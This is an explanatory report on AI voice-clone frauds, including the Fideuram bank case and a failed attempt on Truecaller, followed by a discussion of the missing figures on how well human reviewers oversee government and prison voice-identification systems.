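Some recent frauds have deceived people directly, with no voice identification system involved. In February 2026 the chairman of Fideuram, an Italian private bank, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from the head of its parent company, asking for urgent help with a foreign transaction. A caller using the cloned voice of a senior lawyer then confirmed the request. Gulf News' *Fake executives, cloned voice*, citing Reuters, reports that the chairman had the finance department send about €95 million abroad, mostly to China and Hong Kong.

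The bank noticed irregularities in the transfers only afterwards. It alerted other banks and the authorities, who helped recover more than half of the money, but about €36 million is still missing. The chairman, and perhaps the finance staff, could have stopped the payments, but the message and the call appeared to confirm each other. Both came from the fraudsters, so the call added no independent evidence. Calling the lawyer on a number the bank already held would have provided some.

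Dagens PS's *AI-klonad röst fick banken att skicka 95 miljoner euro*, a Swedish report on the same fraud, also mentions a rare published case of a voice-clone fraud that failed. In 2025 someone called the Swedish company Truecaller with a clone of its chief executive's voice. The employee who took the call checked it, and the company paid nothing. The report does not explain why or how the employee checked, so it is unclear whether the voice or the request seemed wrong. Swedish banks recommend procedures that work in either case, such as requiring two people to approve a payment and calling back on a number found independently.

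### The missing figures

HMRC's 2017 assessment and 2025 privacy notice give no override rate, review time or number of errors caught by staff, and neither do the ethics group's case study or the reports on prison systems by The Intercept, The Appeal, WUFT and Biometric Update. The published numbers mostly describe the size of the systems, such as five million deleted records or 200,000 stored voices. HMRC explains in its privacy notice that it also compares callers with a generic voice model "to determine a false positive rate", but it does not give the rate.

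An override rate alone would be hard to interpret. If a jail sergeant dismissed 30 of 100 alerts, he might have caught 30 false matches or discarded 30 true ones. The jail would also need to find out who was speaking in a sample of the calls, including some he confirmed and some the software never flagged. A bank could check accepted callers against later fraud reports.

Public records requests could reveal some of this. Twenty-two Florida counties gave reporters their Securus contracts, but Clay County withheld even the details of how it paid for the system. The contracts describe what the software is meant to do and how the company recovers its costs. Asking how many alerts officers had reviewed, dismissed and later found to be wrong would reveal more about oversight, if the jail had kept count.
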